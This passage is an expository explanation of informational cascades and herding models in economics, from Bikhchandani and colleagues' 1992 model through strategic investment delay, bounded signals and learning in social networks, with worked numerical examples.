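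An expert who goes first can also help the group. If Ann's precision were 0.95, everyone would copy her and be right 95 per cent of the time, which is far better than 80 per cent. The harm comes from a leader who is just accurate enough to stop others from using their own evidence. The 1992 paper also acknowledges that one person's complete control over everyone else is often unrealistic, and predicts that with richer signals an early expert would instead have disproportionate influence.

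The same expert does more good by choosing later, because earlier choices have then revealed some information and she is more willing than others to go against an existing cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that people should ideally choose in order from the least precisely informed to the most. That order seems unlikely to arise without a rule. If people could decide when to act, everyone would want to wait and watch the others, but the best informed would gain the least from waiting, so they would tend to go first.

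Some courts have judges vote in reverse order of seniority, so junior judges cannot defer to a senior colleague's vote. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted this way, and the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions US Navy courts as a modern case.

The theory has different implications for someone who already knows the right answer and wants others to adopt it. In the 1992 paper's example, an outsider wants to introduce a better sanitary method in a peasant village and can convince one person of its merits. The outsider should choose the person who decides first and is best informed, because the others will follow her. An outsider could spread a bad idea just as effectively in this way.

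### When early public information does harm

Free information can never reduce the expected payoff of someone who decides alone, because she can ignore it. It can reduce the expected payoff of someone in a queue, because it also changes what the people ahead of her do and how much their choices reveal. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this in 1992 with an example that uses the same low, middling and high signals as the earlier proof that cascades eventually start.

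The option is again worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, but the cost of adopting is now 0.555. Signals can be low, middling or high, and middling ones are the most common. The first person puts the chance that the option is worth 1 at 0.333 after a low signal, 0.56 after a middling one and 0.667 after a high one. She adopts after a middling or high signal, though a middling one puts her expected value only 0.005 above the cost.

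Her adoption rules out a low signal. If the second person then has a middling signal, his belief is 0.629, and with a high one it is 0.727. He adopts in both cases. If the first person rejects, or if his own signal is low, he rejects. His expected gain is:

0.445 × (0.629 − 0.555) + 0.055 × (0.727 − 0.555) = 0.0425

The numbers 0.445 and 0.055 are the chances that he finds himself in each of the two situations in which he adopts.

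Now suppose both people hear a very weak piece of public news before anyone chooses. The news is good with probability 0.51 if the option is worth 1 and 0.49 if it is worth 0. Good news leaves the first person's rule unchanged. Bad news lowers her belief after a middling signal from 0.56 to 0.550, just below the cost, so she adopts only with a high signal. She then rejects most of the time, and when she does, the second person can no longer tell whether her signal was low or middling.

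After good news, the second person's expected gain rises a little, from 0.0425 to about 0.047. After bad news, it drops to about 0.015. The two kinds of news are equally likely, so this free and accurate information reduces his average expected gain by over a quarter, to 0.0311 by the 1992 paper's figures, or 0.0312 without intermediate rounding. The expected gain of the first person, who has nobody to learn from, rises slightly, from 0.0115 to about 0.013.

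The example proves that such harm is possible, but its numbers have to be chosen carefully. The cost is set just below the first person's belief after her most common signal, so even very weak news can change her decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that strong evidence released at the start, such as compelling research on the health effects of smoking, is likely to benefit everyone. They are more doubtful about health authorities rushing out preliminary findings, and mention early reports on oat bran and fish oil as ones that might set off a fad. News that comes after a cascade has begun cannot reduce what people learn from one another, because by then they are learning nothing from one another.

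### What the claim of rationality assumes

In the introduction to their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues call it "entirely rational" to take other people's decisions into account, even for someone who places no value on conformity. In the model, this requires people to judge their own evidence well and to understand how others decide. Carol has to know how precise Bob's signal is and how he would have acted on either signal. Dan has to know that Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was, so he also has to know what she knew about Bob. In the survey, this knowledge is common, meaning that everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, and so on.

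A person who doesn't realise that others are imitating may make the same choice as someone who does, but with far too much confidence. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares a rational observer with a naive one who treats every choice as if it revealed a new signal. Suppose both see ten adoptions, each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, and indifferent people follow their own signals. The rational observer puts the odds that adopting is right at a little over 5 to 1, because only the first two adoptions reveal signals. The naive observer counts all ten and puts the odds at almost 4,800 to 1. Both adopt, but the naive observer would need much stronger evidence to change her mind.

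The difference affects what people do when they aren't in a single queue. Suppose people announce their odds instead of adopting or rejecting. Ann has a good signal and announces 7:3. Bob and Carol each see only Ann's announcement, both have bad signals, and both announce even odds. Dan sees all three announcements. If he treats them as three separate opinions, he gets 7:3 in favour of adopting. But the announcements imply one good signal and two bad ones, so the correct odds are 3:7. Dan can get this answer by multiplying Bob's odds by Carol's, which counts Ann's signal twice, and then dividing by Ann's odds. For any given announcements from Bob and Carol, the more optimistic Ann was, the more pessimistic Dan should be.

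In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) call this anti-imitation and show that full rationality requires it in most natural arrangements other than the single queue. They also show that a rational person who never anti-imitates can, in essence, imitate only one of any set of predecessors who have information in common. So the claim that imitation is rational applies only to a fairly narrow kind of copying. It is a mistake to become more confident with each extra member of a crowd whose members have all been watching one another.

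People can understand how cascades work and still rationally join one. Baltag and colleagues showed this by writing out the reasoning in a formal logic that tracks what each person knows about what the others know, without any limit on the number of levels. In their example, an urn holds three balls, two of one colour and one of another. Each person draws one ball in private, puts it back and publicly guesses which colour is in the majority. Everyone knows that a cascade can happen and can recognise one when it does. They still join it, because a cascade in this example is four times as likely to be right as wrong and nobody can do better by leaving. The result also holds for people who merely count the pieces of evidence on each side instead of using Bayes' rule.

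### Whether the group is irrational

Baltag and colleagues call such cases "epistemic Tragedies of the Commons", after the villagers who each gain by grazing another cow on shared land and together ruin it. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue more generally that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If so, advice on how a scientist should reason does not settle how a scientific community should be organised, or vice versa.

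Someone who breaks a cascade by ignoring the crowd and following her own signal is less likely to be right, but she gives those behind her something to learn from. Baltag and colleagues call such people irrational, in quotation marks, and think that science benefits from having some of them. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of explanations in which irrational members make a group rational. They propose treating cascades as a problem of cooperation in producing knowledge. On that view, a person who reveals her signal may be acting sensibly, even if that makes her less likely to be right, provided she cares whether the others get it right. The model excludes this motive by assuming that people get a payoff only from their own choice.

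Whether to call the group irrational depends on what counts as its evidence. If that includes every private signal, then a hundred people who adopt a bad option when most of their signals favored rejecting it have reasoned badly as a group. But nobody in the queue sees all those signals. The members share only the public record of choices, and given that record, following the cascade is the best the group can do. The group fails because so little evidence reaches the record, and no member can fix that by reasoning better about her own choice.

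## Why mass behaviour changes suddenly

A million people in an informational cascade may rely on the choices of only two. In the running example, everyone from Carol onwards follows Ann and Bob, and under the coin-flip rule the social belief stays at 0.753 however long the queue gets. Nobody in the queue is very sure the choice is right, so weak evidence against it can change what people do.

### How little news breaks a cascade

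Suppose that after a million adoptions, a public study indicates that the option is bad. Such studies are right 60 per cent of the time, so the study is weaker evidence than any single person's private signal. It lowers the social belief from 0.753 to 0.670. The next person still adopts if her own signal is good, but a bad signal lowers her belief to 0.466 and she rejects. Her choice depends on her signal again, so the cascade has ended.

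Even a weaker study would have led someone in the cascade with a bad signal to reject the option. Before the news, she puts the chance that the option is worth 1 at 0.567, so contrary news with any precision above 0.567 is enough to change her decision.

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a single public signal, as informative as a private one, could make the next person's action depend on her own signal again. Their 1992 result is slightly stronger because the public signal can be less informative than a private one. This stronger result depends on indifferent people flipping a coin, which leaves others unsure whether Bob had a good signal. If indifferent people follow their own signals instead, the social belief in the cascade is 0.845, and the public signal must be at least as informative as a private one.

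A broken cascade doesn't always reverse. If the next person after the bad study has a good signal, she adopts and the adopt cascade resumes. A reject cascade starts only if two people in a row receive bad signals before the adopt cascade resumes. The chance of this is about 62 per cent if the option is bad and about 11 per cent if it is good. Someone who has seen only the adoptions and the study would put the chance of a reversal at about 28 per cent.

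Favourable news deepens the cascade. If the study had supported the option, an equally strong study against it would only have taken people back to 0.753, and the cascade would have continued. Further adoptions do not deepen the cascade in this way.

Conformity that comes from payoffs or sanctions grows stronger as more people conform, whereas a new study can end a cascade of a million people as easily as one of a thousand. The two kinds of conformity can look the same until news arrives, and a custom that began as a cascade may later acquire sanctions that make it hard to change.

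Contact between groups can also end a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people in France have settled on one choice and people in Britain on the other. Someone who can see what both groups chose, and whose own choice is visible to both, may break one of the cascades. The researchers suggest that groups might benefit from staying apart at first and combining later, because people could then draw on several cascades instead of one.

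### What a trickle of news can do

A series of weak studies usually corrects a mistake, even though a single one often fails to. In the 1992 paper's simulation, signals have a precision of 0.75, and before each decision there is a small chance that an extra signal of the same precision becomes public. Without public signals, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, the figure is 86 per cent, and with ten it is 98 per cent.

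An average of one release per queue achieves so little partly because about 37 per cent of queues receive no news. When news does arrive, it may be misleading, or the old cascade may resume afterwards. With ten releases, news usually challenges a wrong cascade several times, while most news about a correct cascade confirms it. Correct cascades therefore become harder to break over time. In a version with a precision of 0.65 and ten releases, the good signals people can infer outnumber the bad ones by 4.6 on average by the 1,000th person.

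Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove that people eventually settle into the correct cascade if the chance of further news never shrinks towards zero and each item of news is independent evidence. They call this only moderate grounds for optimism, since it may take a long time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give two farming examples that show how difficult this process is to recognise. In one, Iowa farmers interviewed about the years 1928 to 1941 had waited an average of nine years between hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. Bikhchandani and colleagues read this as a possible reject cascade that ended when better information arrived. But a farmer who ignored her neighbours and wanted more proof might have waited just as long.

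In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. The reversal was sudden, but the villagers had eaten the corn by then, and their own experience was much stronger evidence than the weak public signal in the model.

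### When people suspect that the right choice has changed

Behaviour can also reverse without any public news, if people think that circumstances may have changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this with an example in which private signals are right 90 per cent of the time. The option's value stays the same for the first hundred people. It is then redrawn with probability 0.1, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so the right choice changes with probability 0.05. Everyone knows these odds, but nobody sees whether a redraw happened.

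Suppose an adopt cascade is under way by the hundredth person, as one or the other kind almost certainly is. At this precision, and with coin flips for ties, the cascade is right with probability 0.940. The possible redraw reduces the 101st person's confidence in it to:

0.9 × 0.940 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.896

The social belief of 0.896 is just below 0.9, the precision of the 101st person's own signal. If her signal is bad, her belief falls to 0.488 and she rejects. The 102nd person can infer that her signal was bad. If his is good, he adopts and the social belief returns to 0.896. If his is also bad, he rejects too and a reject cascade begins, because even a good signal would raise the 103rd person's belief only to 0.488.

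Two bad signals in a row are therefore enough to reverse what a hundred people were doing. They occur with probability 0.01 if the option is now worth 1 and 0.81 if it is worth 0, so the chance of a reversal is:

0.896 × 0.01 + 0.104 × 0.81 = 0.0935

Reject cascades reverse in the same way and with the same probability. The figure is a lower bound, because people may also hesitate for longer before they switch. Including these slower switches raises the probability to about 0.103, if the value can't change again. Behaviour is therefore about twice as likely to change as the right choice is. If people could see one another's signals, they would almost certainly know the right choice by the hundredth person and would find it again soon after any change. Behaviour would then change with a probability close to 0.05.

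The 0.0935 is made up as follows.

| The old cascade | The right choice | Probability of this case | Probability of this case with an immediate reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stays the same | 0.893 | 0.0089 |
| Right | Changes | 0.047 | 0.0381 |
| Wrong | Stays the same | 0.057 | 0.0465 |
| Wrong | Changes | 0.003 | Less than 0.0001 |

In about 59 per cent of these reversals, the right choice has not changed. Most of these correct a cascade that had been wrong from the start, though an observer who knew only that the right choice was the same might call them whims. Only about one in ten of all reversals abandons a choice that was right and still is.

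Bikhchandani and colleagues present this as a single example and say they believe similar results would hold more generally. But a single possible redraw breaks the cascade only if its probability is above p(1 − p). In their example, p is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.09, and the redraw probability of 0.1 is just above it. With the running example's precision of 0.7, the threshold would be 0.21. A redraw probability of 0.1 would leave the social belief at 0.728, still above 0.7, so the cascade would continue. If indifferent people follow their own signals, the thresholds double, and even the original example produces no reversal.

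### Values that keep changing

A much smaller chance of change is enough to end a cascade if it recurs. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let the right choice switch with a small probability ε after every decision. During a cascade nobody adds new evidence, and the old evidence becomes less relevant with each person. If the social belief is q when one person chooses, the next person starts from:

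(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

Each step brings the belief closer to one half, reducing its distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε. In an adopt cascade, the belief eventually falls to p, and the next person then acts on her own signal. Every cascade therefore ends after a limited number of people, even if no news arrives. The limit is:

log(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / log(1 − 2ε)

If p is 0.7 and there is a 1 per cent chance of change after each person, a cascade can include at most 26 people. If the chance of change is 0.1 per cent, the maximum is 272. More precise signals shorten cascades, because a person with a good signal of her own leaves the cascade more readily. If p is 0.9 and the chance of change is 1 per cent, the maximum is nine people.

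Moscarini and colleagues also find that if ε is at least p(1 − p), people never settle into a cascade on one action, because the evidence goes out of date before enough can build up. If the right choice changes almost every time, it becomes predictable again, and people can fall into a cascade in which they alternate between the two actions regardless of their signals. Neither kind of cascade occurs if ε is between one quarter and three quarters.

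Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, proves that when the right choice keeps changing, people's actions change less often in the long run than their private signals but more often than the right choice, as long as ε is below p(1 − p). Suppose one person chooses in each period, signals are right 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8), and the right choice changes once every 100 periods on average (ε = 0.01). Signals then change about once every three periods. Actions change less often than that, but at least once every 44 periods on average.

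The limit of 44 comes from adding up the longest possible delays. Outside a cascade, people follow their own signals, and one signal against the social belief is enough to reverse it. The chance of such a signal is always above 0.32, so on average fewer than 2.13 people in a row support the current choice before someone goes against it. Each supporter, together with any cascade she starts, takes up at most about 20 periods. That gives just under 43 periods, plus one for the person who changes course.

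Not all of these frequent changes are due to information lost in cascades. Huang also considers people who can see every past signal. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time and the right choice changes once every 100 periods, these people switch about 50 per cent more often than people who see only actions, because they go on reacting to weak signals that people in a cascade would ignore. When signals are very precise and the right choice changes nearly as often as signals mislead, people who see past signals switch less often, because the record stops them from overreacting to one bad signal. So visible signals make behaviour steadier in some cases, as in the 1992 example, but not in all.

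Similar effects can arise within one person's memory. Huang describes a five-period model by Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) in which someone remembers what she did but not the evidence that led her to do it. She changes course less often than she would with a full memory if conditions are fairly stable, and more often if they are volatile. In volatile conditions, her past actions are such weak evidence about the present that she follows her latest signal, although remembering the earlier signals might have kept her from changing course.

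### Waiting to see what others do

In all these models, the queue determines when each person chooses. Investors can often wait instead and learn from what others do, but they miss the returns they could have earned in the meantime, and they learn nothing if everyone else waits too.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analyse this problem for a group of firms. Some firms have an opportunity to invest, and each knows only whether it has one itself. Opportunities are more common when returns are high, so a firm that has one has some reason for optimism, and would have more if it knew that many others had one too. In each period, a firm with an opportunity can either wait or make an irreversible investment. Everyone then sees how many firms have invested. The return does not depend on how many others invest, so firms watch one another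 only for information.

Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper suggest a version with two equally likely states, high returns and low returns. Two firms are enough to show the reasoning. Each has an opportunity to invest with probability 0.7 if returns are high and 0.3 if they are low. Investing costs 0.6 and pays 1 if returns are high and nothing if they are low. Firms value a profit next period 10 per cent less than the same profit now.

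A firm with an opportunity puts the chance of high returns at 0.7, so it can expect a profit of 0.1 from investing immediately.

Suppose the firm waits while the other invests immediately whenever it can. The waiting firm sees an investment with probability 0.58. If it sees one, its belief rises to 0.845 and it can expect a profit of 0.245. If it sees none, its belief falls to 0.5 and it stays out, avoiding an expected loss. Waiting is therefore worth 0.58 × 0.245 = 0.142, or 0.128 after the discount for delay. This is more than the 0.1 it expects from investing immediately, so the firm prefers to wait. The other firm would reason the same way, so they cannot both plan to invest immediately.

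They can't both plan to wait either. If one firm is certain to do nothing in the first period, the other learns nothing by watching it, and waiting reduces the present value of its 0.1 profit to 0.09.

In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each firm with an opportunity invests at once with probability 0.78. The information gained by waiting then just makes up for the delay, so the firm is indifferent between investing at once and waiting. If one firm invests, the other follows in the next period if it can. If neither invests, each firm with an opportunity lowers its belief to 0.58, which is less than the cost of 0.6, and never invests.

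Sometimes both firms have opportunities, and this combined evidence would put the chance of high returns at 0.845. Even so, there is a 4.7 per cent chance that both wait, each takes the other's inaction as bad news, and investment stops for good.

Being able to learn from each other does not raise the firms' expected profit, which is 0.1 each with or without observation. The same is true in Chamley and Gale's general model whenever investing in the first period is worthwhile, because the loss from delay cancels the gain from watching other firms.

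### Surges and collapses

With more firms, they make the same comparison in every period. If firms have become too pessimistic to expect a profit from investing, none of them invests. This reveals no new information, so the collapse is permanent. If firms are so optimistic that even complete information next period would not be worth the delay, they all invest at once. Between these extremes, each firm invests with the probability that makes firms indifferent between investing and waiting.

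Nica (2011) explains in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* that a firm needs to look only one period ahead to work out the value of waiting. If investing looks profitable after the next round of choices, the firm can do no better than invest then. If it looks unprofitable, nobody else will invest either, so no better information will arrive later.

In a large economy, this produces a long quiet period and then a sudden change. Chamley and Gale show that once there are enough firms, adding more increases the number who delay but not the rate of investment. At first, a tiny fraction of firms invest while nearly all the others watch. Once a noticeable fraction have invested, the rest can work out how common opportunities are, and so how good conditions are. If conditions look good, they all invest at once. But a few disappointing periods near the start can make everyone too pessimistic,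 and investment then collapses.

If firms in this large economy are patient, they wait to invest until they are almost certain that returns are high, so the probability of unprofitable investment is close to zero. But investment can still collapse when returns are high, and the economy then stays in a recession that no one has a reason to end.

Whether investment can collapse also depends on how quickly firms can respond to one another. If periods are very short, firms lose little by waiting, and a collapse is possible. The process also finishes quickly, because investment continues only while at least one firm invests in each period, so it lasts no more periods than there are firms. If periods are long, firms lose a lot by waiting, so those with opportunities invest at once and herding is impossible. In the two-firm example, this happens when a profit next period is worth at least 30 per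 cent less than the same profit now.

### When the best informed move first

In Chamley and Gale's model, all firms have evidence of the same quality. In Zhang's (1997) *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, some people's signals are more precise than others', and each person may know only how precise her own is. The best informed again have the least to gain from waiting. Each person decides how long to wait if nobody else acts, and people with more precise signals choose shorter waits.

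The person with the most precise signal therefore moves first. The others can infer from her timing that she knows more than they do, so they copy her immediately. An outsider would see a long pause and then a rush in which nearly everyone makes the same choice.

The rush in Zhang's model is much less reliable than the surge in Chamley and Gale's, where the last firms to invest have seen enough others act to know what conditions are like. In Zhang's model, everyone follows one person's signal, so if that signal has a precision of 0.8, they are all wrong one time in five.

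Zhang concluded that a cascade always occurs, but Cartwright (2015) shows in *Strategic delay and information cascades* that it does so only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The revised equilibrium still includes strategic delay, so the initial pause is a more general prediction than the rush that follows.

Other versions make the timing even harder to predict. Chamley finds, in a later book chapter on delay, that the waiting game generally has several equilibria, so people in the same circumstances may rush or hold back depending on what they expect others to do. In Wagner's (2018) model, someone may invest immediately if people's information makes a cascade possible. Otherwise, all the robust equilibria involve delay, and how long people wait roughly indicates to others what they know.

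*Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades* (Peck and Yang, 2009) models investment when returns keep changing and people in each period can either invest immediately or wait briefly to see what others do. Cascades of investment and of inactivity both eventually reverse, as they do when people decide in a fixed order. But the option to wait makes investment cascades shorter and recessions longer.

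The booms and collapses in these models are changes in how many people act, and none of the models includes a market price that responds to those actions. Adopting costs the millionth person as much as it cost Ann, and a firm that joins an investment surge pays no more than the firms that started it. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that cascades might have some bearing on bubbles and crashes, but noted that their model does not capture these directly, because shares become more expensive as a bubble forms.

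## Which assumptions the result depends on

The 1992 model assumes a fixed cost of adopting. It also assumes that each person receives one of a few possible signals, chooses between two actions and sees what everyone before them chose. Economists have since changed each of these assumptions. Several of the changes remove cascades, but even without a cascade, people can settle on the wrong choice or may take a very long time to find the right one.

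### How strong a signal can be

We can measure a signal's strength by the belief someone would hold if she started from even odds and saw only that signal. Signals are bounded if this belief always lies between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε above zero. They are unbounded if, for every ε above zero, there is some chance of a belief below ε and some chance of one above 1 − ε. Some signals are neither, because they can give arbitrarily strong evidence for an option but only limited evidence against it.

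Two examples from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues show the difference. In both, the signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and higher numbers are better news.

In the bounded example, every signal s is equally likely if the option is worth 0, and its relative likelihood is 1/2 + s if the option is worth 1. A signal therefore multiplies the odds that the option is worth 1 by 1/2 + s. The worst signal halves these odds and the best raises them by half so, starting from even odds, beliefs range from 1/3 to 0.6.

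In the unbounded example, the relative likelihood of a signal s is 2 − 2s if the option is worth 0 and 2s if it is worth 1. Someone who starts from even odds and sees s therefore believes with probability s that the option is worth 1, and s can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

Smith and Sørensen published the main theorem in 2000. If there are two possible states of the world and everyone sees all earlier choices, unbounded signals produce asymptotic learning, which means the social belief converges to the truth as the number of people grows. Bounded signals do not, because the social belief stops improving once it outweighs the strongest possible signal.

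If signals are unbounded, the social belief can't settle anywhere short of certainty. A general theorem about rational beliefs guarantees that it settles somewhere. Suppose it settled at 0.9. Each new person would then have a roughly constant chance of getting a bad signal strong enough to make them reject, and that chance would be higher if the option were bad. Each decision would therefore give observers about the same amount of evidence, and enough decisions would make them certain, so the belief could not stay at 0.9. The same argument rules out every other belief short of certainty.

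### Wrong herds without a cascade

With bounded signals, people can get stuck on the wrong choice even if no cascade ever starts. The bounded example above always works this way. If the social odds that the option is worth 1 are r, an adoption raises them to 3r/4 + 1/2. From even odds, successive adoptions raise them to 1.25, 1.44, 1.58 and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching it. A cascade would need odds of 2, because the worst signal halves them, so every person in the queue has some chance of rejecting.

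That chance shrinks quickly, though. After twenty adoptions in a row it is below one in a thousand, and the chances of all later rejections also add up to a small number. If the option is worth 0, there is a 17 per cent probability that everyone adopts, starting with the first person. Smith and Sørensen call this outcome a limit cascade. People settle on one action, which may be wrong, even though each of them could still have done the opposite. In this example the social belief in a herd of adopters approaches 2/3, so one such herd in three is wrong.

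An observer would find it very hard to tell a limit cascade from a true one, and both are easy to disrupt. In the example, one rejection after a thousand adoptions would return the social odds almost exactly to even.

Bounded signals also tightly limit what a crowd's behaviour can reveal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the social belief never contains more evidence than two of the strongest possible signals. Suppose people start from even odds and the strongest good and bad signals are equally strong. If earlier choices reflect more than one of these signals, the next person follows them whatever her own signal is, and her choice adds nothing. If they reflect one or less, her choice can add at most one more, so the total can't exceed two.

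In the running example, the social belief reaches this ceiling of 49:9 if indifferent people follow their own signals. A few experts whose signals were right 95 per cent of the time would raise the ceiling to 361:1, but the belief might not reach it.

The theorem distinguishes sharply between bounded and unbounded signals, but no data could show which kind a real population has, because nobody can tell extraordinarily rare overwhelming evidence from none at all. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the choice between the two assumptions as largely a matter of convenience. In a queue of realistic length, the frequency of strong signals matters more than which assumption holds.

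### A wider choice of actions

Carol's choice hides her signal partly because she has only two actions. Suppose instead that people name any number from 0 to 1 and lose the square of their error, like the people guessing an average in Banerjee's example. The option is still worth either 0 or 1, so each person does best to name the probability she assigns to its being worth 1. Ann names 0.7 if her signal is good, and Bob then names 0.845 if his is good or 0.5 if it is bad. Their numbers reveal their signals, so the group learns as fast as if signals were public, even though the signals are bounded.

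Lee (1993), in *On the Convergence of Informational Cascades*, found the exact conditions under which people's choices converge on the right one when they face this kind of penalty. A finite list of actions can prevent it, because at least one action is then best for a whole range of beliefs, and a signal that moves someone within that range leaves no trace in what she does. (Lee used "cascade" for any convergence of actions, which is a broader meaning than the usual one.)

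The same thing can happen if a continuous range of choices stops short of 1. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people can name any number from 0 to 0.75, so everyone whose belief is above 0.75 names 0.75. With p = 0.7, two good signals are not enough for a cascade, since a bad signal would bring Carol's belief back to 0.7 and she would name 0.7. After three good signals the social belief is 0.927. A bad signal lowers it only to 0.845, so Dan names 0.75 whatever his signal, and a cascade has begun. If the option is really worth 0, the chance that good signals ever get three ahead of bad ones is (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent. If they do, everyone from then on names 0.75, and otherwise the numbers people name converge on 0.

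Real choices often have such limits. Nobody can rent a scooter for a negative amount of time, and investors tend to place orders in round numbers. Extra options usually help, because people can match their actions more closely to what they know, but Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that an attractive middle option can draw people in before their choices have revealed much. A continuous range of options also helps little if near misses earn nothing, as in Banerjee's model.

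### More than two states, or more than one taste

With two possible states and a finite list of actions, whether people eventually learn does not depend on their starting belief. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three states it can depend on that belief, and that adding one action can restore learning.

In one of Chen's examples, investors decide whether to buy an asset that is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Buying gains 1 if the asset is undervalued. It also gains 1 if the asset is overvalued, because the buyer can profit from the bubble. Buying loses 1 if the asset is fairly valued, and staying out earns nothing. Each investor's signal is the number of the true state plus noise drawn from a standard normal distribution.

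If the three states are equally likely at the start, the first investor buys whatever her signal is. Buying is the better choice as long as the probability of fair value is below one half, and no signal raises it that far. The strongest evidence for fair value, a signal of exactly 2, raises the probability only from 33 to 45 per cent, because such signals are also fairly common in the other two states. Everyone therefore buys, even though a very high or low signal could make an investor almost certain that the asset was mispriced.

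Suppose investors can also sell a small amount, which gains 2 if the asset is overvalued and loses 2 otherwise. People with very high readings then sell, so a long run of purchases becomes evidence against overvaluation. That leaves undervaluation and fair value, and a low or high enough reading can give arbitrarily strong evidence for one over the other. Chen proves that investors then learn the right action from any starting belief. This result depends on the shape of the noise distribution. With a different shape, high readings give only limited evidence against undervaluation, and investors can wrongly herd on buying from every starting belief that gives each state a positive probability.

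Chen's general test is whether signals can supply arbitrarily strong evidence that any given action is a mistake. If they can't do this for some action, people may wrongly herd on it from at least one starting belief. In some cases such beliefs are rare. In another of Chen's examples, people who do not begin in a cascade can herd wrongly only if states 1 and 3 become exactly equally likely at some point, and from almost all starting beliefs they never do.

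All these models assume that people want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen dropped this assumption and found another way for learning to stop, which they call confounded learning. Suppose half the public wants to see a film only if it is violent and the other half only if it is not, and nobody can tell which half another person belongs to. If both kinds of film are equally likely and everyone follows a signal with a precision of 0.7, half of all people see the film in either case. The next person can't learn anything from the size of the audience, so she also has to rely on her own signal. Learning stops even though there is no cascade or herd. In less symmetrical cases, the social belief can start elsewhere and drift to a point where people's choices are similarly uninformative.

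The result depends less on everyone always choosing rationally. Smith and Sørensen found that occasional random or foolish choices do not change what a population learns in the long run.

### Whom people can see

Few people see everyone who chose before them. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) let each person see a randomly determined set of predecessors and know who they are. With unbounded signals, people still learn the truth as long as newcomers almost always see at least one fairly recent predecessor. A newcomer can do as well as that person by copying her, and slightly better by deviating when her own signal is very strong. These improvements accumulate along the queue. Learning fails if a substantial share of newcomers still see only members of a fixed early group, however many people have chosen since.

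Acemoglu and colleagues show that when signals are bounded, learning fails in most familiar arrangements: when everyone sees all earlier choices, when each person sees at most one, and when each sees a fixed number drawn at random. But they also find that learning can succeed when a few people see no earlier choices.

For example, suppose the nth person sees no earlier choices with probability 1/√n and otherwise sees all of them, and only she knows whether she saw them. About 2,000 of the first million people then choose without seeing anyone else's choice, although the millionth has only one chance in a thousand of doing so. During an adopt cascade, anyone who rejects must have seen no earlier choices and had a bad signal. If the cascade lasted for the whole million and p were 0.7, about 1,400 people would reject if the option were bad and about 600 if it were good. People late in the queue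 can easily tell these cases apart, so the social belief converges to the truth. The theorem requires the chance of seeing nobody to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of people who see nobody grows without limit.

The isolation also has to be random. If everyone knew that the people in prime-numbered places saw nobody, those people would still be wrong 30 per cent of the time, however long the queue became. With random isolation, each person's chance of being wrong approaches zero further along the queue. Even then, no herd forms in the strict sense, because every so often someone who sees nobody will get a misleading signal and act on it.

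Seeing only a sample of earlier choices usually leads to worse choices. If each person in the running example sees one randomly chosen predecessor, nobody is right more than 70 per cent of the time. The predecessor is exactly as reliable as the newcomer's own signal, so when the two disagree the newcomer can only guess. Larger samples help until they are reliable enough for people to copy, after which their reliability stops rising. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that herds may not form if samples are small, because there is always a chance that a newcomer will draw a dissenter.

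People may see how many others have adopted but not how many have declined, as with published sales figures. In one model in the survey, they also know nothing about their place in the queue. A reject cascade is then impossible. If seeing no sales made everyone reject, the first person would reject too and nobody would ever buy, so the absence of sales would not be evidence against the product. In a large population, an adopt cascade is almost certain, whether or not the product is good. If people have some idea of how late they are in the queue, poor sales become informative and both kinds of cascade can occur.

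### When people also see results

Visible results make mistakes less common but do not eliminate them. If everyone could see exactly what the first adopter gained or lost, no bad option would survive, but a good option could still fail because nobody tried it. With p = 0.7 and indifferent people following their own signals, Ann and Bob both reject a good option 9 per cent of the time, and then everyone else does too. Without visible results, people would settle on rejecting it 15.5 per cent of the time.

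Seeing the results of earlier choices also reveals little about an option that no one tries because another is good enough. In an example from the survey, action a yields either 1 or −1 and action b yields either 2 or −2. If early signals favour a and the first person to try it gains 1, everyone may keep choosing a even if b would have yielded 2. Similarly, a more accurate online review can make a wrong cascade more likely if it persuades people to stop exploring the alternative too soon.

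### Whether more connections help

Like early public news, seeing one more earlier choice can help a person decide but make her own choice less informative to others. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines which pattern of observation is best for the last person in a queue. Suppose three people each have a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, and reject when indifferent. If the second person can't see the first person's choice, the third effectively has three independent signals and is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If the second can see that the first rejected, she rejects too, whatever her own signal. Her choice in that case doesn't reveal her signal, and the third person's overall accuracy falls to 93.6 per cent.

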